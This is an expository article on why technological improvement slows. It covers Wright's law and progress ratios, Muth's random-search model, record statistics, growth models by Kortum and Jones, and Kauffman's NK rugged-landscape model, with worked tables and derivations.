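# Rugged design landscapes and models of why technological improvement slows

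## How slowing improvement is measured

Technological improvement is the fall in a product's cost, or the rise in its performance, as people redesign the product and the way they make it. It usually comes through many small changes, and the early changes tend to bring more improvement than the later ones. One family of models explains this pattern by treating improvement as a search across a design landscape, an imagined terrain made up of all the possible designs of a product. Each design is a point whose height represents its performance, and designs that differ in a single part are neighbours. A searcher, which may be a firm, an engineer or a computer program, tries changes and keeps those that help. When the parts of the product affect one another, the landscape becomes rugged, meaning that neighbouring designs differ greatly in performance, and the searcher can end up on a low peak far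 from the highest one.

Two rival explanations for slowing are that performance nears a physical ceiling, as in the S-shaped growth curves of *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, and that searchers use up the easy ideas first. In the models here, improvement slows without either effect, because the better a design is, the fewer of the possible changes would improve it.

### Wright's law

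The usual measure of improvement comes from aircraft factories. In 1922 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, began studying how the cost of an aeroplane varied with the number built, and he published his findings in 1936. He plotted cost against each aeroplane's place in the production sequence and got a falling curve that became a straight line on logarithmic scales. His samples were small. Mishina points out in *Learning by New Experiences* that one series had fewer than 150 aeroplanes and another fewer than 40. Wright thought costs fell because workers became more proficient, fewer changes confused them, machine setup time was spread over more aeroplanes, and better tooling let the firm employ less skilled labour.

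A straight line on logarithmic scales is a power law. If y is the number of units produced so far and c the cost of the latest one, then

c(y) = c(1) · y^(−α),

where α, the improvement exponent, measures how fast cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies cost by the same factor, 2^(−α), which engineers call the progress ratio. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give 0.8 as a typical value. Solving 2^(−α) = 0.8 gives α ≈ 0.32. If the 100th unit costs $1,000, the 200th costs $800, the 400th $640 and the 800th $512. A high progress ratio therefore means slow improvement, which is easy to get backwards. RAND's *An Airframe Production Function* has two names for this case, the "Eighty Per Cent Curve" and the "Minus One-third Curve"; an exponent of exactly one third corresponds to a ratio of 79.4%.

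The best-documented early case is the B-17 bomber. Boeing's Seattle plant spent 142,837 hours of direct labour on each of the five airframes delivered in September 1941, and 15,316 hours on each airframe delivered in August 1944. Mishina fitted Wright's formula to the monthly figures and obtained an exponent of 0.472, which means that labour per airframe fell by 27.9% with every doubling of cumulative output.

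According to Colasuonno's *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (1967), Wright's original law was slightly different from the modern one, because it described the average labour cost of all the aeroplanes built so far. J. R. Crawford, using data from the Second World War, restated it for the cost of each successive unit. The choice matters little in the long run. If the average falls as y^(−α), total cost grows as y^(1−α), and the cost of one more unit is close to (1−α) times the average, so it falls with the same exponent.

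*Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry* (Asher, 1956) examines at length the more serious question of whether the line is straight. In Colasuonno's summary, one of Asher's arguments is that if each operation in a product's cost follows its own straight line, the line for total cost is straight only when all the lines have the same slope. The slopes often differ. W. Z. Hirsch found an average progress ratio of 87.1% for machining and 75.4% for assembly. At those ratios, if a product's labour hours start out half machining and half assembly, the first doubling reduces the total to about 81% of its former value. After ten doublings, machining, which improves more slowly, makes up about four fifths of the remaining hours, so the next doubling reduces the total only to about 85% of its former value.

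### Three senses of slowing

The claim that improvement slows is ambiguous without a stated denominator. Gains are commonly measured per attempt, per unit produced or per calendar year.

The models in later sections count attempts. An attempt is one proposed change that the searcher tests and then keeps or rejects. If cost falls as a power of the number of attempts m, then one more attempt lowers cost by a fraction of about α/m on average. With α = 1/3, the attempt after the 100th lowers cost by about 0.33%, and the attempt after the 10,000th by about 0.0033%. Each halving of cost then requires eight times as many total attempts, so a searcher who has made 100 attempts must reach 800 to halve the cost and 6,400 to halve it again.

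Factory records count units rather than design attempts, since firms log what they ship and seldom log what they try. To compare a model with these records, researchers have to assume some number of attempts per unit. McNerney and colleagues assume one. This is convenient but can be wrong, because a laboratory can test hundreds of variants and sell none of them, and a factory can make a million copies of an unchanged design. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) cite work by Funk and Magee on technologies that improved significantly while production experience hardly accumulated. In such cases, gains per unit look very large, though gains per attempt may be shrinking as usual.

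Gains per calendar year also depend on how quickly attempts are made. Suppose two firms have each made 1,000 attempts and α is 1/3 for both. One continues at a steady 100 attempts a year. The other increases its attempts at a continuous rate of 10% a year, making 105 in the first year and more each year after.

| Year | Steady firm: attempts so far | Steady firm: fall in cost over the next year | Growing firm: attempts so far | Growing firm: fall in cost over the next year |
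|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3.1% | 1,000 | 3.3% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 1.6% | 2,718 | 3.3% |
| 20 | 3,000 | 1.1% | 7,389 | 3.3% |
| 50 | 6,000 | 0.5% | 148,413 | 3.3% |

Both firms face the same diminishing return on each attempt, but only the steady firm's progress slows from year to year. If attempts grow as e^(gt), where t is time in years and g is the growth rate, and cost falls as attempts to the power −α, then cost falls as e^(−αgt). This is an exponential decline at a constant yearly rate of α times g, here one third of 10%. To sustain that rate, the growing firm must double its attempts about every seven years, and it makes about 15,600 of them in the fifty-first year.

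Sahal made this argument in 1979, for production instead of attempts. He showed that if cumulative production grows exponentially and cost falls exponentially with time, then cost must also fall as a power of cumulative production, which is Wright's law. The exponential fall with time is called Moore's law, after the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. The two laws therefore describe the same curve when production grows exponentially, even though Moore's law treats progress as driven by time and Wright's law treats it as driven by experience.

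### What the cost records can and cannot separate

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected cost and production data for 62 technologies and found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, as Sahal's argument requires. Each technology's measured Wright exponent was also close to the value given by Sahal's formula, the yearly rate of cost decline divided by the yearly growth rate of production. Wright's law forecast costs only slightly better than Moore's law. Lafond and colleagues found the same relation between the exponent and the two rates using a different statistical method and data on 51 products.

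A constant yearly rate of improvement is therefore not evidence that improvement has stayed equally easy, since effort may have grown fast enough to make up for the difficulty. *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (Basnet and Magee, 2017) lists such rates, ranging from 3 to 65%, for 27 technologies. A constant rate doesn't prove that improvement has become harder, either. Lafond and colleagues mention a study by Magee and others in which cost kept falling exponentially in fields where experience, measured by yearly patents, did not grow exponentially, so the power law relating cost to experience did not hold in those fields.

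Steady growth in production also makes it hard to predict what would happen if attempts suddenly came faster, because experience and time increase together and a regression cannot separate their effects on cost. Causation can run the other way too, since a lower price attracts more buyers and so increases production. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, avoided both problems by studying American arms production in the Second World War, when military needs set demand and output rose and then fell. Output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed for each car kept falling more or less throughout.

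Across their whole dataset, which included cost data on more than 500 products, Lafond and colleagues attributed about half of the fall in cost to experience and half to a time trend independent of experience with the particular product. The B-17 fits this pattern less well. Its labour hours rose again to 21,357 per airframe in December 1944, as Boeing cut production, and Mishina rejected cumulative output as the cause of the earlier gains. The larger dataset does not support Mishina's conclusion as a general rule, though products differed widely in how much experience helped.

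The even split changes the arithmetic above. If a 3.3% yearly decline came entirely from experience, doubling the growth rate of production would raise the decline to 6.7%. If only half of it came from experience, the decline would rise to 5%.

### Components, interactions and Simon's safe

These measurements do not explain why cost should fall as a power of experience, or why α should be large for one product and small for another. The models address both questions by representing the product's internal structure.

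The components of a bicycle, for example, are the parts that a designer can change, such as the frame, the saddle, the chain and the cluster of sprockets on the rear wheel. (In a factory, a component can also be a step of the process, such as moving a box across a room, which a forklift or a conveyor belt can do.) Changing the saddle doesn't affect the other parts, so the change succeeds if the new saddle is better or cheaper. Changing the rear cluster from eight sprockets to eleven requires a narrower chain, a different gear lever and usually a different derailleur, the mechanism that shifts the chain. The cluster interacts with these three components, meaning that changing it alters their cost or performance. The change succeeds only if the four parts together are better or cheaper overall, so a good new cluster may fail because of the chain it requires. Basnet and Magee describe how such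 interactions ordinarily lead designers to go back and forth among the affected components until they find an acceptable combination.

The economist Herbert Simon gave the classic account of why search takes so much longer when parts can't be tested separately. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he imagined a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar who can only test complete combinations must try, on average, half of the 100^10 possibilities, or fifty billion billion. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time, with about 50 trials for each and 500 in all.

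Real products resemble cases between these extremes. If a click came only when a pair of neighbouring dials was right, the burglar would face five pairs with 10,000 settings each and would need about 25,000 trials. If five dials had to be right together, the number would be ten billion. The number of trials grows exponentially with the size of each group, but only in proportion to the number of groups. The comparison is harsh because a nearly correct setting does not help open a safe, while a bicycle can be somewhat better than the last one. Simon thought that the safe example might exaggerate the savings from solving a problem in parts.

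Simon's other illustration has two watchmakers who build watches of 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by the telephone. The first builds each watch in a single run, and it falls apart whenever he puts it down unfinished. The second builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, so he loses only the one he is working on when interrupted. Assuming a 1% chance of interruption as each part is added, Simon estimated that the first watchmaker needs about four thousand times as long per watch. An exact calculation on the same assumptions gives about two thousand times, which would still put him out of business.

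Most real systems fall somewhere between the sound safe and the clicking one, and Simon calls many of them "nearly decomposable". Their subsystems interact strongly within themselves and weakly, though not negligibly, with each other. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided by thin partitions into cubicles. Within hours, the cubicles in any one room reach the same temperature, almost regardless of the other rooms. Over several days the temperatures of the rooms even out too, and by then one thermometer per room is enough to track them. In the short run each subsystem behaves almost independently, and in the long run it depends only on the aggregate behavior of the others.

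Simon's two propositions describe how a system behaves over time, and applying them to design is a further, though natural, step. A bicycle's brakes form one tight group and its gears another, so a designer can work on either for a long while before the frame, which carries both, constrains the changes. The gain from each design attempt should then depend less on how many components the product has than on how many a single change affects. McNerney and colleagues later turned this idea into a formula for α, but improvement slows even in the simplest model, where components don't interact.

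## Random trials on a single component: Muth's model of 1986

The simplest of these models treats the whole product as a single component and assumes the searcher has no skill. Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, explained Wright's law as the result of random search within a fixed population of technological possibilities. On each attempt, the searcher draws one version of the component at random, learns its cost, and adopts it only if it is cheaper than the one in use. The cost after t attempts is therefore the lowest among t random draws.

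### Why cost falls as a power of attempts

Suppose that the component costs 1 at the start and that every cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely on each draw. McNerney and colleagues give a short derivation for this case. If the current cost is c, a new draw falls below it with probability c. A draw that does so is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and c, so the new cost averages c/2 and the saving is also c/2. Multiplying the probability of success by the average saving gives the expected change per attempt:

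dc/dt = −c · (c/2) = −c²/2.

When the current cost is 0.1, one attempt in ten succeeds and the average success saves 0.05, so the expected saving per attempt is 0.005, or 5% of the current cost. When the current cost is 0.01, one attempt in a hundred succeeds and the average success saves 0.005, so the expected saving per attempt is 0.5% of the current cost.

The solution of the equation is c = 2/(2+t), which falls as 1/t once t is large. All t draws exceed a given cost x with probability (1−x)^t, and integrating this from x = 0 to x = 1 gives the exact average cost, 1/(1+t). The rough equation's solution ends up too high by a factor of two because the equation squares the average cost, while the expected saving depends on the average of the squared cost. That average is almost twice the square of the average cost, since searches that have been unlucky so far improve much faster than the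 rest.

The exact formula also has a slow start, which Muth counted among the facts a theory should explain. Going from one attempt to two lowers the average cost by a third, from 1/2 to 1/3. Going from 10 to 20 lowers it by 48%, and each later doubling comes closer to halving it. Muth's theory also allows cost reduction to stop eventually. If the cheapest possible version cost 0.1 instead of nothing, only the part of the cost above 0.1 would follow the power law, and the curve would flatten as it neared that floor.

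### The difficulty exponent

A cost that halves with every doubling of attempts falls much faster than the typical progress ratio of 0.8 implies, so very cheap versions must usually be rarer than they are in the uniform distribution. McNerney and colleagues assume that the chance of a draw costing less than c is proportional to c^γ, where γ is the difficulty exponent. With γ = 1, the uniform case, one draw in ten costs less than 0.1 and one in a hundred less than 0.01. With γ = 3, the chances are one in a thousand and one in a million.

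The derivation has the same steps as before. A draw succeeds with probability c^γ, and a success saves c/(γ+1) on average, so

dc/dt = −c^(γ+1)/(γ+1),

and in the long run cost falls as t^(−1/γ). There is a quick way to see why. After t attempts, the best cost should be near the level that only one draw in t beats. Setting c^γ = 1/t gives c = t^(−1/γ). The improvement exponent α is therefore 1/γ, and γ = 3 gives a progress ratio of 79.4%.

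This exponent depends only on the low-cost end of the distribution. Two populations with very different average costs produce the same long-run slope if their cheapest versions are equally rare. If a product has n components that don't interact, and each attempt changes one of them, the product needs n times as many attempts to reach a given cost, but α stays the same.

McNerney and colleagues admit that nobody has a good independent measure of γ. A value of 3 was chosen because it reproduces the usual progress ratio, and the one-component model cannot predict which products will improve quickly.

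### How often an attempt succeeds

A success in Muth's model is a draw that beats all earlier ones, called a record. Among the first k draws, each is equally likely to be the best, so the k-th draw is a record with probability 1/k. This holds for every continuous distribution of costs, a property that *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series* (2017) calls universal.

The expected number of successes in N attempts is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. For large N, this is close to ln N + 0.577, and *Extremes and Records* (2019) describes its growth as very slow. A thousand attempts produce about 7.5 successes on average, including the first draw, which always counts as one. A million produce about 14.4, so the last 999,000 attempts add fewer successes than the first thousand. The number varies between searches, with a standard deviation of 2.4 successes after a thousand attempts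 and 3.6 after a million.

Progress is also irregular. After any number of attempts, there is an even chance that the same number again will produce no improvement. A searcher who has made 1,000 attempts may improve the design on the next one, but has about a one in eleven chance of making another 10,000 without success.

Even a small number of successes can greatly reduce cost, because each one lowers it in proportion to its current level. In the uniform case, each success multiplies the cost by a random fraction between 0 and 1. Over many successes, the cost typically falls by a factor of about 2.7 per success, so 14.4 successes reduce it by a factor of nearly two million. McNerney and colleagues explain the power law as the result of two exponentials, because cost falls exponentially with the number of successes while the wait for each success grows exponentially.

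Plant breeding comes close to the kind of search Muth had in mind. Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, had already described applied research as drawing from a distribution, an idea they took from their study of sugarcane. Between 1929 and 1939, a breeding station in Barbados tested about 1,800 seedlings for each of the first five successful varieties in a new programme, and about 2,700 for each of the next nine.

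Pure random search would have produced a much steeper decline. The first five varieties took about 9,000 seedlings and the next nine about 24,300. By the formula for records, those later seedlings should have produced only 1.3 new bests. The breeders chose their crosses for desired traits rather than at random, and a variety could presumably succeed commercially without beating every earlier one.

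The station's older programme, which relied on random crosses, needed 13,000 seedlings per success in the same decade. Evenson and Kislev concluded that searching one population brings diminishing returns, while basic research provides better populations to search. In their model, if basic research raises the average of the distribution by a fixed amount each year and the yearly number of trials is constant, technology eventually improves at the same rate. More trials per year keep technology at a higher level relative to basic knowledge but don't change the long-run rate. Without basic research, the expected gain from one more trial eventually drops below its cost, and the search ends.

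### When the aim is higher performance

The distribution affects the size of the successes but not their number. This is easiest to see when the searcher wants the highest performance instead of the lowest cost. The size of the successes then depends on the upper tail of the distribution, which determines how rare very good designs are. The best of K draws lies roughly at the level that one draw in K exceeds.

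| Distribution of performance | 1,000 draws | 1 million draws | 1 billion draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 0.999999999 |
| Normal, mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| Pareto, β = 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

In the uniform case, performance has a ceiling, and the best of the first thousand draws almost reaches it. The exponential distribution has no ceiling, but high values are rare. *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) explains that when a draw beats the current best, the margin is also exponentially distributed. Each success therefore adds 1 unit on average, however high the best already is, so the average percentage gain shrinks as the best rises.

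The Pareto distribution has a thick tail, in which the chance that a draw exceeds x is x^(−β), and a smaller β makes the tail thicker. The best of K draws grows as K^(1/β), so when β = 3, each thousandfold increase in draws multiplies the best by ten. Successes remain equally large in percentage terms as the best rises. With β = 3, a draw that beats the current best has a 75% chance of beating it by at least a tenth, whether the best is 10 or 1,000. With the exponential distribution in the table, that chance is about 50% when the best is 7 and 25% when it is 14.

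Muth's law for costs is equivalent to the Pareto case. If performance is the reciprocal of cost, such as units per dollar, then a cost distribution with difficulty exponent γ gives performance a Pareto tail with β = γ. Wright's law therefore depends on a specific assumption about how common excellent designs are. Random search alone ensures that successes become rarer, but if performance had an exponential tail, it would grow only as the logarithm of the number of attempts.

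### From one product to the whole economy

Economists have used the same mathematics to explain why growth continues as research gets harder. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, began by observing that research employment in the United States had increased sixfold in four decades, while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. In his model, researchers draw ideas for making better versions of existing goods, and they can patent an idea only if it is better than all earlier ideas for that good.

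Suppose researchers have had K ideas for a good and the total grows by 4% a year. They have about 0.04K new ideas in a year, of which a fraction 1/K are records. K cancels out, leaving 0.04 patents per good per year. Exponentially growing research therefore produces a constant flow of patents, whatever the distribution.

For productivity to grow at a constant rate, each patent must also bring the same average percentage improvement. In an earlier version of the work, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), Kortum proved that only the Pareto distribution makes the size of these improvements independent of the level already reached. Productivity then grows at the growth rate of K divided by β.

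The model fits the trends better than the numbers. Kortum cites estimates that correspond to a β above 10, which means that doubling all past research would raise productivity by about 7% at most. With parameters in line with these estimates, the model can match the share of resources devoted to research, but industrial research then accounts for only 10 to 20% of productivity growth.

Jones (2023) showed in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that growth does not need a Pareto tail if the number of draws rises fast enough. He treats an idea as a recipe that either includes or leaves out each of N known ingredients, so there are 2^N possible recipes. Ten ingredients give about a thousand recipes, twenty about a million and thirty about a billion, matching the columns of the table. With an exponential tail, the performance of the best recipe rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of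 recipes, and so in proportion to N. If N grows by 2% a year, so does the best recipe's performance.

This result doesn't hold for every thin tail. With a normal distribution, growth is steady but half as fast. With the Gompertz distribution, whose tail is thinner still, performance rises by constant amounts, so percentage growth fades. The lognormal tail is slightly too thick for steady growth, so growth accelerates without limit.

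The two theories make different predictions about patents. With thin tails, each new idea is a smaller percentage improvement than the last, so steady growth requires more new ideas each year. Kortum counted only patents from domestic inventors, because foreign inventors' patents generally don't come from research done in the United States. The United States granted domestic inventors about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. Jones prefers the total, since a country benefits from ideas wherever they originate. In 2019 that total reached 390,000, and the domestic count had also risen, to 186,000.

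Changes in patent law may explain part of the increase. However, a separate count of breakthrough patents, based on the novelty and influence of their text, rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, though it changed little between 1950 and 1980. The evidence favours growing numbers of small improvements, but it can't establish the shape of the tail.

A more basic difficulty is that somebody has to evaluate the recipes. Thirty ingredients make about a billion recipes, and each additional ingredient doubles the number. A searcher that tested a billion recipes a year would need about one year for 30 ingredients, two for 31 and four for 32. Jones replies that experts can dismiss most combinations immediately, as chess grandmasters do with bad moves, and spend time only on the good ones. That is plausible, but it means that experts can predict performance from what they already know,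 which Muth's searcher cannot do.

### Draws that ignore the current design

In all of these models, the draws are independent. Jones leaves open what happens when recipes that share many ingredients perform similarly. Because of this assumption, Muth's searcher learns nothing from a success about where to look next. If costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the current cost is 0.001, the average proposal costs 0.5, or 500 times as much as the version in use. An engineer would normally modify the existing part instead.

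In *Method for optimal search on a technology landscape*, Kauffman, Lobo and MacReady (2001) criticised models of this type, including Muth's, for neglecting how a firm's present state guides its search. McNerney and colleagues concede that an intelligent designer should do better than random draws.

The objection affects whether improvement slows at all, as well as how quickly it slows. Suppose each proposal modifies the current design, and its cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to twice the current cost. Half of all attempts then succeed, however good the design already is, and an average success halves the cost. Expected cost falls by a quarter with each attempt, so improvement never slows. Improvement slows in Muth's model because the design gets better while the proposals do not.

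A model in which the searcher modifies the current design therefore needs another reason for good modifications to become scarce. It must also specify which designs are close to one another and how similar their performance is, which a list of independent draws cannot do. Kauffman's NK model specifies both by dividing the design into interacting components.

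## Many interacting components: the NK model, 1987 to 1996

The picture of a landscape with many peaks comes from genetics. Sewall Wright, a geneticist and the elder brother of the Theodore Wright who studied aeroplane costs, published it in 1932 to explain what happens when the effect of one gene depends on others. He reasoned that if genes interact, a population can evolve towards any of several good combinations, depending on where it starts (Altenberg, 1997, *NK Fitness Landscapes*). Wright compared these combinations to peaks and was especially interested in how a population might leave a low peak for a higher one.

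More than fifty years later, there was almost no theory of how a search proceeds on such a landscape. Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, began with the extreme case in which neighbouring designs have unrelated heights. Kauffman and Weinberger (1989), in *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, then described a family of landscapes that goes from smooth to completely random as a single number, K, increases. Kauffman's book *The Origins of Order* (1993) made the model widely known. The model's parts originally represented genes or amino acids, but they can also represent the components of a product.

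### Building a landscape from N and K

A product has N components, and each comes in a few alternative versions, usually two. Each component makes a contribution to performance that depends on its own version and on the versions of K other components. With two versions each, these K+1 components have 2^(K+1) possible combinations. For every combination, the modeller draws a random number between 0 and 1 and enters it in a table for that component. The performance of a design is the average of its N contributions:

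W = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)/N.

The tables stay fixed during the search, so a given design always has the same performance. Kauffman and Weinberger justified the random numbers by arguing that real interactions are too complicated to model one by one, though their statistical effects may still be simple. The modeller also chooses which K components affect each contribution, either the nearest ones in a row whose ends are joined or a random selection.

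Suppose that, for the bicycle parts from the first section, the sprocket cluster's contribution depends on the chain, the chain's on the derailleur, and the derailleur's on the cluster, so N = 3 and K = 1. Each part has an old version (0) and a new version (1). The contributions below are made up.

| Cluster, chain, derailleur | Cluster's contribution | Chain's contribution | Derailleur's contribution | Performance | Better neighbours |
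|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 | none (local peak) |
| 001 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 000, 011, 101 |
| 010 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 000, 011, 110 |
| 011 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 111 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 000, 101, 110 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 111 |
| 110 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 111 |
| 111 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.87 | none (highest peak) |

An adaptive walk moves from a design to a better neighbour until no neighbour is better. Suppose the searcher starts at 010, a new chain on an otherwise old bicycle, with a performance of 0.33. Fitting the new derailleur raises performance to 0.43, so the searcher keeps it. Going back to the old chain would lower performance to 0.37, so the searcher rejects that change. The new cluster then raises performance to 0.87. All three possible changes would now make the bicycle worse, so the walk ends.

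This walk happened to find the best design. If the searcher had first tried going back to the old chain, the walk would have ended at 000, with a performance of 0.60. A more careful searcher who tested all three neighbours of 010 and took the best would also have ended at 000. From there, changing one or two parts doesn't help, and only replacing all three gives a better bicycle.

### No interactions and complete interaction

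When K = 0, each component has one version that is better regardless of the other components. The landscape has a single peak, and every adaptive walk reaches it. In a random starting design, about half the components are the worse version, so the walk takes about N/2 steps.

Improvement slows even on this smooth landscape. If j of the N components are still in the worse version, changing a randomly chosen component is an improvement with probability j/N. If 10 of 20 components start in the worse version, the first improvement takes two attempts on average and the last takes 20. All ten improvements together take about 59 attempts on average.

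When K = N−1, every contribution depends on every component. Changing any one of them redraws all the contributions, so a design's performance gives no information about its neighbours. A design is a local peak if it is the best of a group of N+1, consisting of itself and its N neighbours. The chance of this is 1/(N+1), and since there are 2^N designs, the expected number of local peaks is

2^N/(N+1).

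With 20 components, this gives 1,048,576/21, or about 50,000 peaks.

Kauffman and Weinberger counted the peaks for intermediate values of K by starting 10,000 walks on each of ten landscapes with N = 16. They found an average of 26 peaks for K = 2, 184 for K = 4, 1,109 for K = 8 and 4,370 for K = 15. The formula gives 3,855 for K = 15, and they could not explain the difference. Chance probably isn't the cause, because the number of peaks on completely random landscapes of this size has a standard deviation of only about 41. An error in the computation seems more likely.

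### Why a walk slows down and then stops

Kauffman and Levin used rank to explain why improvement slows on a completely random landscape. A design in the middle of the ranking is worse than half of its neighbours. The first better neighbour found is equally likely to have any of the higher ranks, so on average it lies halfway to the top. About a quarter of its own neighbours are better still, and after the next step about an eighth are. The expected number of attempts needed to find a better design therefore doubles with each improvement, from two to four, eight and sixteen.

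Up to this point, the search behaves like Muth's random trials, in which each success makes further successes rarer. But Muth's searcher can keep drawing new versions forever, while a design with 20 two-version components has only 20 neighbours. Once fewer than one design in 20 is better than the current one, there is a good chance that no neighbour is better, in which case the walk ends at a local peak.

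Kauffman and Levin estimated that a walk starting from the worst design takes at most about log₂(N−1) steps, where N is the number of components. That is 4.2 steps for 20 components and 10 for 1,000. Their estimate is too high because it treats every step as average, and lucky steps shorten a walk more than unlucky ones lengthen it. Altenberg gives ln(N−1), or 2.9 and 6.9 steps. In Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations with N = 96, walks on completely random landscapes averaged 5.1 steps, between Altenberg's 4.6 and Kauffman and Levin's 6.6.

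Since the waits double, their sum is about twice the last one, and the number of attempts in the whole walk is roughly proportional to N. A product with 1,000 fully interacting components would stop improving after perhaps seven successes and about a thousand attempts, although it has 2^1000 possible designs. Walks from any one starting point can reach very few of its peaks. Even with 20 components, Kauffman and Levin's rough upper estimate implies that walks from the worst design can reach fewer than 150 of the 50,000 peaks.

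Choosing the best neighbour at every step makes the walk even shorter. According to Kauffman and Levin, such a walk takes fewer than two steps on average, because the best of N neighbours already has a 37% chance of being a local peak. The searcher must also test all the neighbours at each step.

### How similar nearby designs are

Between the two extremes, a change affects some contributions and leaves the rest alone. Two designs have the same contribution from a component if they agree on all K+1 components in its table. Otherwise the two contributions are independent random numbers. The correlation between the performances of two designs is therefore the share of contributions that they have in common, which Chen and Tang (2025), in *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*, call the epistatic overlap. Averaged over all pairs of designs that differ in d components, it is

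ρ(d) = C(N−d, K+1) / C(N, K+1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the probability that K+1 components chosen from N include none of the d that differ.

For a single change, the formula simplifies to 1 − (K+1)/N. With 20 components, neighbours have a correlation of 0.95 if K = 0, 0.85 if K = 2, 0.70 if K = 5 and zero if K = 19. Designs that differ in five components have correlations of 0.75, 0.40, 0.13 and zero for the same values of K. Altenberg gives a simpler formula for randomly chosen interactions, (1 − d/N)(1 − K/(N−1))^d, which is exact for one change and somewhat too high for several.

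A model based on modifying the current design has to explain why good modifications become scarce, and the correlation explains this. Changing one component redraws K+1 contributions, and the new ones average 0.5 however good the old ones were. With N = 20 and K = 2, changing one component of a design with a performance of 0.6 gives 0.585 on average, a loss of 0.015. If the design's performance is 0.8, the same change gives 0.755 on average, a loss of 0.045. The better the design, the more an average change lowers its performance and the less likely a change is to improve it.

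### Long jumps

A searcher on a local peak can try changing many components at once, which Kauffman and Levin called a long jump. If the new design differs in enough components, its performance is unrelated to the current design's, and the jump is effectively a random draw from the whole landscape. Local peaks can't stop such a search, but the wait between improvements keeps doubling. Kauffman and Levin concluded that the number of improvements grows as log₂ G, where G is the number of rounds of trials.

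They tested this on the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 100 cities and random rearrangements of the route, the number of improvements grew with the logarithm of G, by about 0.8 for each doubling of G. The rule predicts 1, while the formula for records, in which successes grow as ln G, predicts 0.69, which is closer.

Smaller changes worked better on the same problem. Swapping two cities brought rapid improvement at first, but the search stalled after about 60 successes. Making two or three swaps at a time kept producing improvements. Four swaps were slower than three, and long jumps were slower still. Kauffman and Levin argued that a searcher who has found a good hill wastes that information by jumping off it.

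The best distance depends on how good the current design is. Suppose a product has 100 components and K = 4. Changing one component then leaves a correlation of 0.95 between the old and new designs' performance, while changing 60 leaves almost none. If performance is normally distributed, the expected gains per attempt are as follows, in standard deviations, with rejected attempts counted as zero.

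| Current design | One component changed | Sixty components changed |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Two standard deviations above average | 0.08 | 0.008 |

A long jump is about three times as productive as a small change for the average design and about a tenth as productive for the good one. Kauffman and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated the best search distance for a firm that pays more to test more distant designs. The firm should search far from its current methods while they are poor or average and close to them once they are good.

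Kauffman and Levin expected a long search to alternate between long jumps and small changes. The searcher finds a promising region through early long jumps, climbs to a local peak through small changes, and then has to wait for a long jump that lands on a better hillside. Each wait should be more than twice as long as the one before, because the searcher has also climbed since the last jump.

### Why peaks sink towards the average

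Kauffman and Weinberger ran adaptive walks on 100 landscapes for each combination of N and K. These are their averages for N = 96, with each component interacting either with its nearest neighbours in the row or with randomly chosen components.

| K | Height reached, nearest | Height reached, random | Steps, nearest | Steps, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | – | 48.8 | – |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 45.2 | 46.9 |
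| 4 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 37.3 | 44.5 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 27.7 | 34.7 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 19.3 | 21.6 |
| 48 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 8.9 | 9.3 |
| 95 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

A walk climbs higher when components have a few interactions than when they have none. With K = 0, each component offers a choice between two random numbers, and the better of the two averages 0.67. With K = 2, each table has eight entries, so there are more good combinations, and the landscape is still smooth enough for a walk to find many of them. Chanda (2021), in *An Algorithm to Effect Prompt Termination of Myopic Local Search*, repeated the experiment for N = 16 on 10,000 landscapes and found the same pattern, with heights of 0.66 for K = 0, 0.71 for K = 2 and K = 4, and 0.64 for K = 15.

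As K grows further, the heights fall towards 0.5, the average of all designs. Kauffman called this the complexity catastrophe. It happens because, when K = N−1, a design's performance is the average of N unrelated random numbers. The standard deviation of such averages is 0.289/√N, so they cluster more tightly around 0.5 as N grows. The walk ends near the level that only one design in N exceeds, which is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. This multiple grows far more slowly than √N, so the walk's advantage over a random design shrinks.

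For smaller K, Durrett and Limic (2003), in *Rigorous Results for the NK Model*, give a helpful approximation. Suppose the components form separate blocks of K+1, with complete interaction inside each block and none between blocks. Each block then behaves like a small, fully interacting product, and the walk should end at a height of about

0.5 + 0.289 · √(2 ln(K+1)/(K+1)).

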